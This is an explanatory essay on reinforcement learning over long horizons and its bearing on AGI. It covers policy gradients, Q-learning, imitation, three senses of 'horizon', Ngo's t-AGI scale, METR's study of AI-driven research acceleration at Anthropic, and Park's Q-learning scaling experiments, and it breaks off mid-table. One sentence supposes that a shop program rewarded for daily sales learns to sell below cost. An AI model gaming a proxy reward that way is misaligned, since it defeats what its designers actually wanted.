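# Long-horizon decision making with deep learning and reinforcement learning, and why it matters for AGI

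## Sequential decisions, reinforcement learning and three meanings of "horizon"

Long-horizon decision making means choosing well over a long series of steps, where early choices limit later ones and the results may show only after weeks or months. Much paid work is like this. A manager or a research chemist, for example, commits money and time long before learning whether the plan was sound. In artificial intelligence, the subject belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program improves its choices using the rewards that follow them. Researchers now combine these methods with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and apply them to language models, the networks that produce text by predicting it. How soon anyone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly depends on whether this combination can master long series of decisions.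 AGI here means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid to do.

### The parts of a sequential decision problem

Suppose someone runs a small shop for a year. Each morning the owner checks the shelves, the bank balance and the weather forecast, which together form the observation. The owner then chooses what to order and what to charge, which is the action. The day's profit or loss is the reward. The policy is the rule the owner uses to choose an action based on the observation. It may always choose the same action for a given observation, or it may give each possible action a probability. The year's full sequence of observations, actions and rewards is one trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Because luck affects the return, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the years that could follow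 from that policy.

The problem is sequential because today's action changes tomorrow's situation. An owner who spends all the cash on umbrellas in a dry May cannot buy ice cream in June. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts such problems with choosing an advertisement for a web page, where the choice affects whether the reader clicks but not which page comes up next.

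The observation often leaves out part of what matters. The shop owner cannot see what the rival across the street is planning and has to infer it from weeks of falling sales. Theorists therefore distinguish the observation from the state, which is the full condition of the world at that moment. When the two differ, a good policy needs some memory of the past. Murphy points out that computing the best policy exactly is then intractable for nearly any realistic problem, so practical systems act on a summary of the history.

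### How much a distant reward counts

Most reinforcement learning does not add up the rewards at face value. It multiplies each by a discount factor, written γ, once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the weights 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on sum to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so one pound a day forever is worth 100 pounds today. A reward 1,000 days away has a weight of 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a million pounds then is worth about 43 pounds now.

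The discount keeps the return finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Murphy interprets it as a probability, so that an agent with discount factor γ acts as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. Setting γ = 1 − 1/T therefore makes the agent look roughly T steps ahead. How much time this covers depends on the length of a step. For a robot that acts every tenth of a second, a factor of 0.99 covers about ten seconds. For the shop, with one decision a day, it covers about 100 days, and the payoff from a January decision that arrives 300 days later keeps only 5% of its weight. A factor of 0.999 would extend the range to about 1,000 steps. When the length of the task is fixed and known, one can remove the discount by setting γ to 1, but this does not make learning easier.

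### Three ways to learn a policy

*Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) sorts reinforcement-learning methods by whether they learn a policy directly, value estimates from which a policy follows, or both. It places imitation learning, which uses no rewards, alongside these methods.

**Policy gradients** work on the policy directly. The program begins with a policy that gives every action some probability, and runs the shop, usually in simulation, for many separate years, drawing its actions at random according to those probabilities. It then compares the return of each year with the average. If the average is 30,000 pounds and one year brought in 34,000, the program adjusts the policy so that every action of that year becomes slightly more likely in the situation in which it occurred. After a year below the average it makes the actions less likely. In symbols,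 the change to the policy's parameters θ is proportional to

(G − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where G is the year's return, b the average, and π(aₜ | sₜ) the probability that the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ; the symbol ∇ stands for the direction in θ that raises that probability fastest. The surplus of 4,000 pounds multiplies the push for every action of the good year, including the foolish ones, and only the averaging over many years separates the two. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that came after it. Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy these methods provably settle on a policy that no small change would improve, but that their estimates are so noisy that they can take a long time over it.

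**Value learning** takes a detour through prediction. Q-learning, its best-known form, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a: the return to expect from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Once these numbers are right, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. After each step the program corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

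Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is a small learning rate. Suppose the program estimates the value of restocking a half-empty shop on Monday at 500 pounds. It restocks, and the shop loses 200 pounds that day. On Tuesday morning the best available action has an estimated value of 900 pounds. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate for Monday's restocking would be −200 + 0.99 × 900 = 691 pounds if it were based only on this experience. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the old estimate a tenth of the way there, from 500 to about 519.

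The 900 was itself only an estimate. Learning one estimate from the next is called bootstrapping. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that this lets the program update at every step, while methods that average complete returns have to wait for the end of the episode. But an error in Tuesday's figure passes into Monday's. Q-learning can also learn from anyone's records, including those of a previous owner with a different policy, whereas basic policy gradients need fresh experience from the policy being trained.

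Many current systems combine the two approaches in actor–critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic learns values that are used to judge the actor's choices. In model-based methods, the program first learns to predict how the shop responds to its actions, then plans with those predictions. Murphy presents these methods as a remedy for the large amount of trial and error that the others need.

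All of these methods face two difficulties, exploration and credit assignment, which Precup's lecture *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI* treats as central to the subject. Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find better ones. A simple way to do this is to take the action that looks best on nine days in ten and pick one at random on the tenth. Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure. If the shop does well in December, the cause may be the new window display or a supplier contract from March.

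**Imitation learning** avoids both difficulties by training a policy to copy an expert from records of the expert's work, such as a previous shop owner's diary of each morning's situation and each day's orders. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the learner treats each day in the diary as a separate exercise in predicting the expert's action from the situation. The theoretical study *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the basic error as the share of steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. The learner sees no rewards and runs no experiments, which makes training cheaper and more stable. The aim is to perform about as well as the expert, so a mediocre shopkeeper's diary teaches a mediocre policy. The diary also covers only the situations that the shopkeeper encountered, so the learner has no example to follow if it ends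 up in a different one.

### What deep learning adds, and where text prediction fits

For a very small problem, the policy or the values fit in a table with one row per situation. A shop with 50 products and ten possible stock levels for each already has 10⁵⁰ situations, and Precup gives about 10¹⁷⁰ positions for the board game Go. No program will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs action probabilities or values. Because similar inputs tend to yield similar outputs, experience with one half-empty shelf carries over to others not seen in training. The network can also take in raw material such as images or text, which no one could list in a table. However, some guarantees are lost, and Q-learning, which is dependable with a table, may diverge with a network.

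Deep networks also made imitation the basis of today's language models. Such a model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In terms of sequential decisions, the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the people who wrote the training text are the experts. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token the writer chose. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this kind of imitation is the dominant method in both pretraining, the long first phase on general text, and the supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples that follows.

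The parallel is limited because, while a model is only writing, its environment contributes nothing, and the next situation is just the old text with one more token on the end. In the shop, the environment also affects what happens next, since customers can stay away and deliveries can arrive late. A language model meets that kind of environment once it operates software or deals with people over many turns, and developers then add reinforcement learning to the imitation. The model begins that training with a policy copied from a vast number of human writers, whereas the shop program began with random behaviour.

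### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers on these subjects use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities.

The decision count is the number of successive choices a task requires. This is the usual meaning of "horizon" in theoretical work, and Foster and colleagues write it as H. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, similarly defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions from start to completion. The count depends on what counts as a single decision. A year in the shop is 365 decisions if the owner decides daily and 12 if monthly. A 2,000-token report is 2,000 decisions to a theorist of text prediction, but may be a single action to an engineer who counts only finished documents.

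The feedback delay is the time, or the number of steps, between a choice and the signal that shows whether it was good. The shop's owner gets some feedback every evening, but may not learn until the following winter whether a lease signed in January was a good choice. A delay of many steps can be short in clock time. A game of Go lasts around 200 moves, but a computer can play one against itself in far less time than two people would need, and Precup remarks that the successes in such games relied on extensive simulation. Nobody has a simulator that accurately predicts how customers on a particular street will respond to a new shop, so the owner has to wait the full year to find out.

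Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the task, however long the machine takes. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, uses this sense in its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it estimates a model succeeds half the time. Chen and colleagues distinguish that measure from their own step count, and both from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system retains anything between sessions. A program with a short text window could complete a very long task by repeatedly summarising its progress.

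The three quantities don't have to grow together, but they tend to in an ordinary job, which may be why people readily treat them as one. The figures below are rough illustrations.

| Task | Decision count | Feedback delay | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game, 15 actions a second | 9,000 | seconds to minutes | 10 minutes |
| Choosing a treatment for one patient in a medical trial | 1 | months to years | under an hour |
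| Translating a novel, with an editor checking each day's pages | tens of thousands | a day | months |
| Running a small shop | 365 or more | a day to a year | a year |

Murphy models a clinical trial as a series of one-step problems, since one patient's treatment does not affect which patient comes next. Each problem has the shortest possible horizon in number of decisions, but if the outcome is survival after five years, the learner waits five years for each result. The trial as a whole also involves a few larger choices, such as the dose and when to stop, none of which shortens the wait. The video game requires thousands of decisions, but the score appears on the screen almost at once. A program that masters it has shown that it can handle many decisions, but very little about whether it can learn from results that come late. Similarly, an AI system that completes the translation has done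 work that would take a human months, while being corrected at least once a day.

### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether the methods described above, or close relatives of them, can produce a system that makes hundreds of dependent choices well when feedback on them arrives months later. Some argue that AGI must be able to do such work and that progress on it with reinforcement learning has been slow, so AGI is further off than one would infer from short tests. Others hold that language models are already getting better at it through further reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. A third group thinks the missing piece is continual learning, i.e. lasting improvement from experience gained during use, without a separate training run.

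## Why AGI is said to need competence over long horizons

The case for judging AI by long projects starts from what it would take to replace a worker. A system that drafts letters and fixes software faults faster than any employee is useful, but if it can't carry a project from spring to autumn, the employer still needs the employee. In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI means an AI system that can replace people in most economically valuable work.
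2. Such work consists of projects lasting weeks to years, in which feedback comes late and is hard to interpret.
3. Success on short tasks does not guarantee success on long ones.
4. So one must judge progress towards AGI by competence over long horizons, and high scores on short tests say little about how near it is.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman counts a system as AGI once it can take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. He complains that researchers test AI on "neatly encapsulated" tasks, which come with everything needed to solve them and have answers that are easy to check, because those tests are the easiest to run. In the slower of his two scenarios for the following decade, AI excels at such tasks but makes little headway on problems that take people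 more than a few hours, because long problems offer a vast range of possible steps and nobody knows how to train the kind of strategy and taste needed to choose among them. Benjamin Todd expects faster progress, but in *The Case for AGI by 2030* he allows that AI may fail at ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context over a long time, and so "remain a tool".

Newman explains the economic consequence with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for the gain from speeding up part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

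1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An engineer might spend half the week on self-contained coding problems and the other half working out what customers want and which features to drop. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the engineer's output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. If the coding took no time, the factor would be 2. So even if AI became perfect at every short problem in the job, the company would still have to pay someone to do the rest.

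### Grading a system by the time an expert gets

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defined a scale linking AGI to task length in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has time t for the task. His examples of t range from one second to one year.

| Time the expert gets | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
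| 1 second | answering trivia, recognising objects |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
| 1 month | founding a startup, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | basically everything |

Here t is the task length as defined in the previous section, so a month's work counts as a month even if a system finishes it overnight.

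On this scale AGI is a matter of degree, and a system can be far above human level at one task length and below it at another. Ngo expects that by the time a system beats experts at tasks of length 100t, it will be much better than any human at tasks of length t. A working month is somewhat over 150 hours, so the first system to match experts on month-long projects should already be far better than them at anything that takes an hour. If he is right, superhuman exam results should appear well before a system reaches the one-month grade, so they don't show that it is close.

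Ngo gives several reasons why longer tasks should be harder. People struggle to stay coherent over time, even though evolution presumably selected for it. The longer a language model works on something, the further it drifts from the situations it saw in training. Training on longer tasks takes more computation, as Ajeya Cotra assumed in her forecast of AI timelines. It also takes more real time, so developers can gather less data. In 2023, Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. When asked in the comments, he guessed that this time horizon might grow tenfold every 18 months. By what he called this "very haphazard" estimate, systems would be able to work coherently over several days in six or seven years.

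The person who had pressed him expected growth to accelerate. In this person's view, systems that were really good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more training to manage much longer ones, and would also speed up AI research. This challenges the third premise. It doesn't refute the premise as worded, because "does not guarantee" is a weak claim, but the argument needs a stronger one. If skill at half-hour tasks usually carries over to month-long ones after modest extra training, short tests are a good guide to AGI.

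Another commenter thought that task length was the wrong thing to measure. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, he had developed concepts so specific to the device that he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser, a question nobody had raised before. Summarising a 10,000-page book would also take a person a month, but he thought AI would soon manage that, whereas novel lidar design was "forever beyond" language models without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all month-long tasks at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than one would otherwise think. He also doubted that AI would soon match a summary that an expert had a full month to write.

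Another objection in the same discussion, about the top of the scale, was that learning to be a surgeon or a mathematician takes much longer than a year. A system that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would leave work for people as new professions appeared, so it would not be AGI by Newman's definition, which includes future jobs.

The measure t also doesn't distinguish long tasks from tasks with late feedback. Ngo puts both writing an operating system and founding a startup at one month. But a programmer writing an operating system can test the code every few minutes, while a startup founder may go a month or a year without learning whether anyone will pay for the product. A system trained on tasks whose results a program can check might well reach the one-month level on the operating system but remain far from it on the startup, and the second premise describes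 work like the founder's.

### Other meanings of AGI

The first premise is a definition of AGI, and the objection to it is that people use the term in other ways. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, argues that "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022. The original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways, but it was clearly general in a way that earlier AI had not been. If generality is the test, AGI may have arrived with ChatGPT, even though it could not carry out a long project.

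Forecasters have proposed narrower milestones, several of which appear in the Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*. One is PASTA, a system that could automate the human work needed to advance science and technology. Another is the fraction of the cognitive tasks of 2020 that AI has automated. PASTA would demand more long-horizon skill, because fully automating science would require AI to steer research programmes that run for years, while the fraction of 2020's tasks automated could rise a long way through short tasks alone.

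Even if AGI is defined as AI that can replace human workers, whether it needs competence over long horizons depends on how much of their work it must be able to do. Suppose that steering long projects takes up 10% of paid working time, and that AI can do everything else. That AI would meet a standard of doing most paid work but fail Newman's standard of 95%. No experiment can settle which threshold should define AGI. Under any definition, however, an AI system cannot take over a job entirely until it can do the parts of that job that run for months. It is an empirical question how many jobs have such parts and how large those parts are.

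### Dividing a long project into short tasks

Much paid work is shorter than the second premise suggests. Ngo himself puts "most tasks in white-collar jobs" at one hour. He writes that projects that take people longer than a year "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context". Companies already divide work this way, and few employees in a large one understand everything it is doing. If AI can do any subtask that takes a day, a person or another AI agent could assign the subtasks and combine the results.

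Suppose a bakery gives itself a year to start selling frozen bread to supermarkets. Most of the project divides easily into pieces, each with a clear result that somebody can check within days. One agent collects the supermarkets' requirements, another compares the prices of freezers, and others design the packaging and draft the contract. A baker runs forty trials of the dough, each taking half a day and producing a loaf that someone can taste.

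The bakery had to choose its goal before working on any of these pieces. It chose to sell to supermarkets, but cafés might have been the better choice. It will take a year or so of sales to find out, however well the bakery does the packaging.

The plan can also fail even when each part seems to be going well. The bakery expects to get 140 pence a loaf and to spend 130: 55 on ingredients, 20 on packaging, 25 on freezing and storage, and 30 on delivery. By month five, each of the four costs is 5 pence over its estimate, which whoever checks it accepts as close enough. The loaf now costs 150 pence, so the bakery will lose 10 pence on every one it sells. A sensible coordinator could easily prevent this by having someone add up the costs each week. It is harder to guard against problems that nobody thought to check for, such as shoppers gradually losing interest in frozen bread.

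An agent working on a long project also needs to remember why people made earlier choices. Suppose a baker rejects the cheapest flour in month two because the bread crumbles after thawing. In month seven, an agent told to cut costs finds a cheaper flour and switches to it. The recipe lists the flour but not the reason for choosing it. Written notes would help only if whoever kept them in month two guessed which of several hundred small reasons would matter five months later.

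In mathematics, working out what the subtasks are can be most of the achievement. Ngo's example of a very long project is the proof of Fermat's last theorem, a problem from the seventeenth century. Mathematicians did not realise until the 1980s that a conjecture about elliptic curves, if true, would settle it. Before then, nobody could have assigned the subtasks that led to the proof, because nobody knew what they were.

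Dividing the project therefore shortens each worker's task from a year to a day. The coordinator may make fifty weekly decisions while the others make thousands of small ones. But it still takes just as long to learn whether the main choices were good. If a person coordinates, AI does most of the hours of work but not the whole project. If an AI agent coordinates, it needs long-horizon competence, though for far fewer decisions than if it did everything alone. In early 2025, Newman doubted that agents would soon coordinate this well. In his slow scenario, they "do a poor job of navigating between subtasks" and of deciding when to revise the overall plan. He listed coherent planning over hours, on the way to months, among the signs that would count against this forecast.

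Anyone measuring such systems must also decide how much coordination to allow. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR points out that its test tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. It asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that AI could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the project with no help. The tests include no back-and-forth with a human, so their results can't settle which meaning is right. A system might manage such a project with feedback years before it could do it alone.

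### Faster research with people still in charge

AI could have large effects while people still do the coordinating. Todd argues that systems able to finish multi-week projects might speed up AI research, and then science and technology generally, "whether we call these systems AGI or not". In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two camps at a workshop on automating AI research. One takes AI companies' growing use of AI in their own research as a sign that full automation is coming, while the other sees it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it was delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI, but that a system able to design its own successor did not exist yet. METR (2026), reviewing one of the company's risk reports in May, objected that its argument did not account for the possibility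 of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

METR then looked for such a speed-up inside the company and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

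METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the current acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* (2026). If the contributions add up, growth without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The timing is consistent with METR's guess, because the scores began to climb faster around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Code output also suggests that AI contributed. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree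 with the note.

As in the bakery, people still choose the goal and judge the results, while AI does the pieces in between. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR as writing that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of them. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

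The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The 1.4 might mean that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or that it tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. Rodriguez also reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from an unusually large training run and also arrives at 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity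 gain at up to twelvefold, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would have risked giving others "a road map" for going faster. METR had wide access and drew its own conclusions, so the study is better evidence than a company's account of itself. Still, the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration rests largely on METR's judgment. Public evidence supports the growth in scores more firmly, although the size of that growth depends on the comparison.

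The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so a doubling there does not show that AI has improved at choices whose results come months later. But the study weakens the argument that AGI must be distant because AI has weak long-horizon skills. That argument assumes that researchers will keep solving the remaining problems at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace, a problem that would have taken them ten years takes five, even though the AI could not have run the research itself. Newman's slow scenario already included AI that made the search for breakthroughs twice as fast, and he still did not expect AGI by 2035, because he thought breakthroughs would be rare and further progress harder. AI may also speed up research on long horizons less than other research. Researchers can test ten ideas for a better coding model in a day, but they need a year to test whether an AI system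 can run a business well for that long.

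## The case that reinforcement learning breaks down over long horizons

The case against reinforcement learning is that a program learns less from each result as the number of decisions behind it grows, which makes a year's wait for each result a bigger problem. On a long task, the program may never reach a success to learn from. When it does, it is hard to determine which decisions were responsible. Bootstrapping avoids the wait for the final result, but it lets small errors build up.

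### Finding a first success

Imagine a lock that opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right, and that gives no sign of progress before it opens. A program that chooses at random succeeds with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about once in a million tries. Until then every attempt earns zero. In the policy-gradient formula, the return and the average return are both zero, so the policy doesn't change, and the millionth attempt is as random as the first. At a thousand tries a second, the program can expect to wait about 17 minutes for its first success. With 40 choices instead of 20, it can expect to wait 35 years.

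The number of choices makes the problem hard, and so does the lack of feedback on each one. If the lock clicked at every wrong choice, a program that remembered the clicks would open it after at most 20 mistakes. Designers can sometimes provide such feedback by rewarding partial progress, but they then have to know what progress looks like. A program that runs a shop and is rewarded for each day's sales may learn to sell everything below cost.

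A better starting policy also helps a lot. If the program already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it opens the 20-choice lock about once in eight tries. Language models start reinforcement learning with a similar advantage because they have first learned to imitate people. But the success rate falls quickly as the number of choices grows, and at 200 choices the same program would succeed about once in 1.4 billion tries. The lock is a worst case because any mistake ruins the attempt and there is only one solution, whereas a shop can have a good year in many different ways.

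### Telling which decisions mattered

Suppose the program does get results. The shop owner now makes one either-or choice a day. A good choice adds 10 pounds to the year's profit and a bad one takes 10 pounds away, but the owner sees only the total on 31 December. The policy starts by choosing at random. For the choice on day t, the policy-gradient estimate is

gₜ = (G − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where G is the year's total and b is the average total, here zero. If each day has its own adjustable parameter (the log-odds of making the good choice), the last factor is +½ after a good choice and −½ after a bad one. Separating that day's own 10 pounds from everything else gives

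gₜ = 5 ± ½ × (the total from the other 364 days)

The 5 is the signal, which pushes the policy towards the good choice whichever one the owner made. The rest is noise, which averages to zero over many years but is large in any single year. The other 364 choices typically move the total by 10 × √364, or about 191 pounds. Half of that is about 95, so the noise is about 19 times the signal.

Averaging over N years divides the noise by √N, so the owner would need 364 years of records just to make the noise as small as the signal. With H decisions, the ratio of noise to signal is √(H − 1), and the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to H. Crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it often helps, but it does nothing here because the only reward comes after the last action.

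This calculation is pessimistic in that a neural network treats similar days alike, so one year gives it many examples of roughly the same choice. The wait also grows far more slowly than in the lock, where each added choice doubles it. Without a simulator, though, the owner would have to wait all 364 years.

### Errors that pass from one estimate to the next

Researchers call each correction of one value estimate from the next a backup. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, work out how errors add up along a chain of such estimates, for a fixed policy in a task without chance events. Let Qₜ be the estimated value at step t and eₜ the mismatch between that estimate and its target:

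eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values have no mismatch. So the error in today's estimate, εₜ, equals today's mismatch plus the error in tomorrow's estimate, which in turn contains tomorrow's mismatch, and so on to the end of the task at step H:

εₜ = eₜ + εₜ₊₁ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

If every backup adds a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the first step of a 1,000-step task is off by 10. The average squared mismatch, the usual measure of training success, would be only 0.0001, so a developer watching it would think training had gone very well.

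Errors in random directions partly cancel, and Xu and colleagues show that their total then grows with the square root of the horizon, which gives about 0.3 in this example instead of 10. Q-learning, however, is known to overestimate. It takes the highest of several estimated values, which is often one that happens to be too high. A discount factor also limits the total error. At 0.99 the total can't exceed 1, but this is achieved by giving little weight to the distant results the program was supposed to learn about.

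A more direct remedy is to make fewer backups. An n-step return adds up the rewards actually received over n steps and only then uses an estimate:

target = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ)

With 50-step returns, 1,000 steps need only 20 backups, and a bias of 0.01 in each adds up to 0.2. But each target then includes 50 days of random variation in profit. If chance typically moves one day's profit by 100 pounds, independently of other days, it moves the 50-day total by about 700. *Transitive RL* (2025) describes this as the standard trade-off, in which longer returns reduce the accumulated bias but increase the variance.

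When the program learns from somebody else's records, longer returns have another drawback. The 50 days include the previous owner's choices, which may be worse than those the new policy would make. By Xu and colleagues' formula, if each recorded choice is on average 0.001 worse, the value at the start of a 1,000-step task is about 0.98 too low, nearly five times the 0.2 error left over from the backups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) adds that such returns make it unclear whose policy the learned values describe. Model-based methods avoid this by computing returns from simulations of the new policy, but those returns are only as accurate as the model.

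### The claim that Q-learning does not scale

Seohong Park, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Berkeley, argues in his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that this accumulation of bias still keeps Q-learning from scaling. He observes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from board games to the reasoning of language models, came from on-policy methods such as policy gradients, which need fresh experience. Games and text are easy to generate, but a robot would need more than several months to produce as many samples as developers use to train a language model this way, with a person standing by to reset it. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can reuse any data, and one such method has trained a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes.

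Park asks whether off-policy methods keep improving with more data and computation. He distinguishes width, the ability to do more tasks of similar difficulty with one model, from depth, the ability to solve harder and longer tasks. Earlier studies had already demonstrated improvement in width, but he believes Q-learning falls short in depth, on problems needing "more than (say) 100 semantic decision steps". He thinks accumulating bias also explains why practitioners almost never set the discount factor above 0.999.

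Both approaches are therefore hard to use for training a program to do year-long work. On-policy methods suffer much less from accumulated bias, but they need many years of fresh experience. Q-learning could use the records that companies already have, but its errors build up over horizons this long. Park doesn't draw a conclusion about AGI. He says he is highly optimistic about Q-learning in the long run, but that it needs better algorithms first.

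The evidence comes from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), which used four very hard simulated tasks from or based on OGBench, a public collection of robot problems. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into a given arrangement. In two others, the arm has to press the right combination of buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, with 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. For each task, the researchers generated datasets of up to one billion steps, a thousand times the usual size. The recorded robots moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered at random, without being given the goals that the researchers would later test.

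The researchers removed other difficulties to isolate the effect of the horizon. The programs learned entirely from the records, so exploration played no part. They received exact positions instead of camera images, and the test left out goals that required much generalisation beyond the data. Even so, none of the four standard methods, one of which was pure imitation, solved all four tasks. With a billion steps of data, all four methods scored zero on the eight-cube task. On the 20-button puzzle, the best method reached 19% because it solved one of the five test arrangements almost every time and never solved the others.

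Park and colleagues then looked for other explanations. They enlarged the network to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, and trained for five times as long. They tried different architectures, learning rates and batch sizes. Some changes helped on the maze, but none helped much across all the tasks. On shorter tasks, with two cubes or a 16-button puzzle, the standard methods generally improved with more data. This suggests that the scripts produced adequate data and that the methods did poorly on the other tasks because those tasks were longer.

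A longer version of the lock, with between 256 and 4,096 states, showed the mechanism more closely. A wrong choice sent the program back to the start. The dataset covered every choice in every state, so the program did not have to find the solution by chance. Q-learning showed similar mismatches during training with one-step and 64-step backups. But the one-step values were much further from the correct values, and the errors grew with distance from the end, as the formula predicts.

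The figure of 100 semantic steps is less certain than these results. The essay doesn't define a semantic step. If it means something like picking up a cube or pressing a button, the failures began well below 100. The cube and puzzle datasets contain about ten million such actions in a billion environment steps, or roughly one per hundred. A 24-button Lights Out puzzle never needs more than 24 presses, since pressing a button twice cancels out. The experiments therefore support Park's claim about depth, but they don't show where the limit is, and 100 looks too high for one-step methods.

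### Choosing subgoals first

Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses long horizons by dividing the policy into levels. In the common two-level version, a high-level policy πʰ(w | s, g) takes the state s and the final goal g as input and chooses a subgoal w. A low-level policy πˡ(a | s, w) then chooses actions to reach that subgoal. In the maze, the high level might choose the next corner, and the low level would move the legs to get there.

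There were good reasons to expect this to help. If the high level chooses a subgoal every 50 steps, a task of 1,000 steps becomes 20 high-level choices. Trying random corners takes the robot to new parts of the maze, while random leg movements make it fall over. In the earlier noise calculation, the ratio for a single choice drops from about 32 to about 4. The values of the high-level choices also need only 20 backups.

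Using two levels also makes the policy easier to learn. Even with perfect values, a single-level policy has to learn the best leg movement for every combination of position and distant goal, which depends on the layout of the whole maze. The low level only has to learn to walk to a nearby point. Park and colleagues treat this difficulty as separate from errors in the values, and they tested remedies for each. One method used n-step returns with an ordinary policy, another used two-level imitation without any values, and their own method, SHARSA, shortened the horizons for both the values and the policy. SHARSA proposes 32 subgoals similar to those in the recorded data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and then imitates the recorded way of getting there.

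| Method, with a billion steps of data | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard off-policy method, one-step backups | 0% | 16% | 16% |
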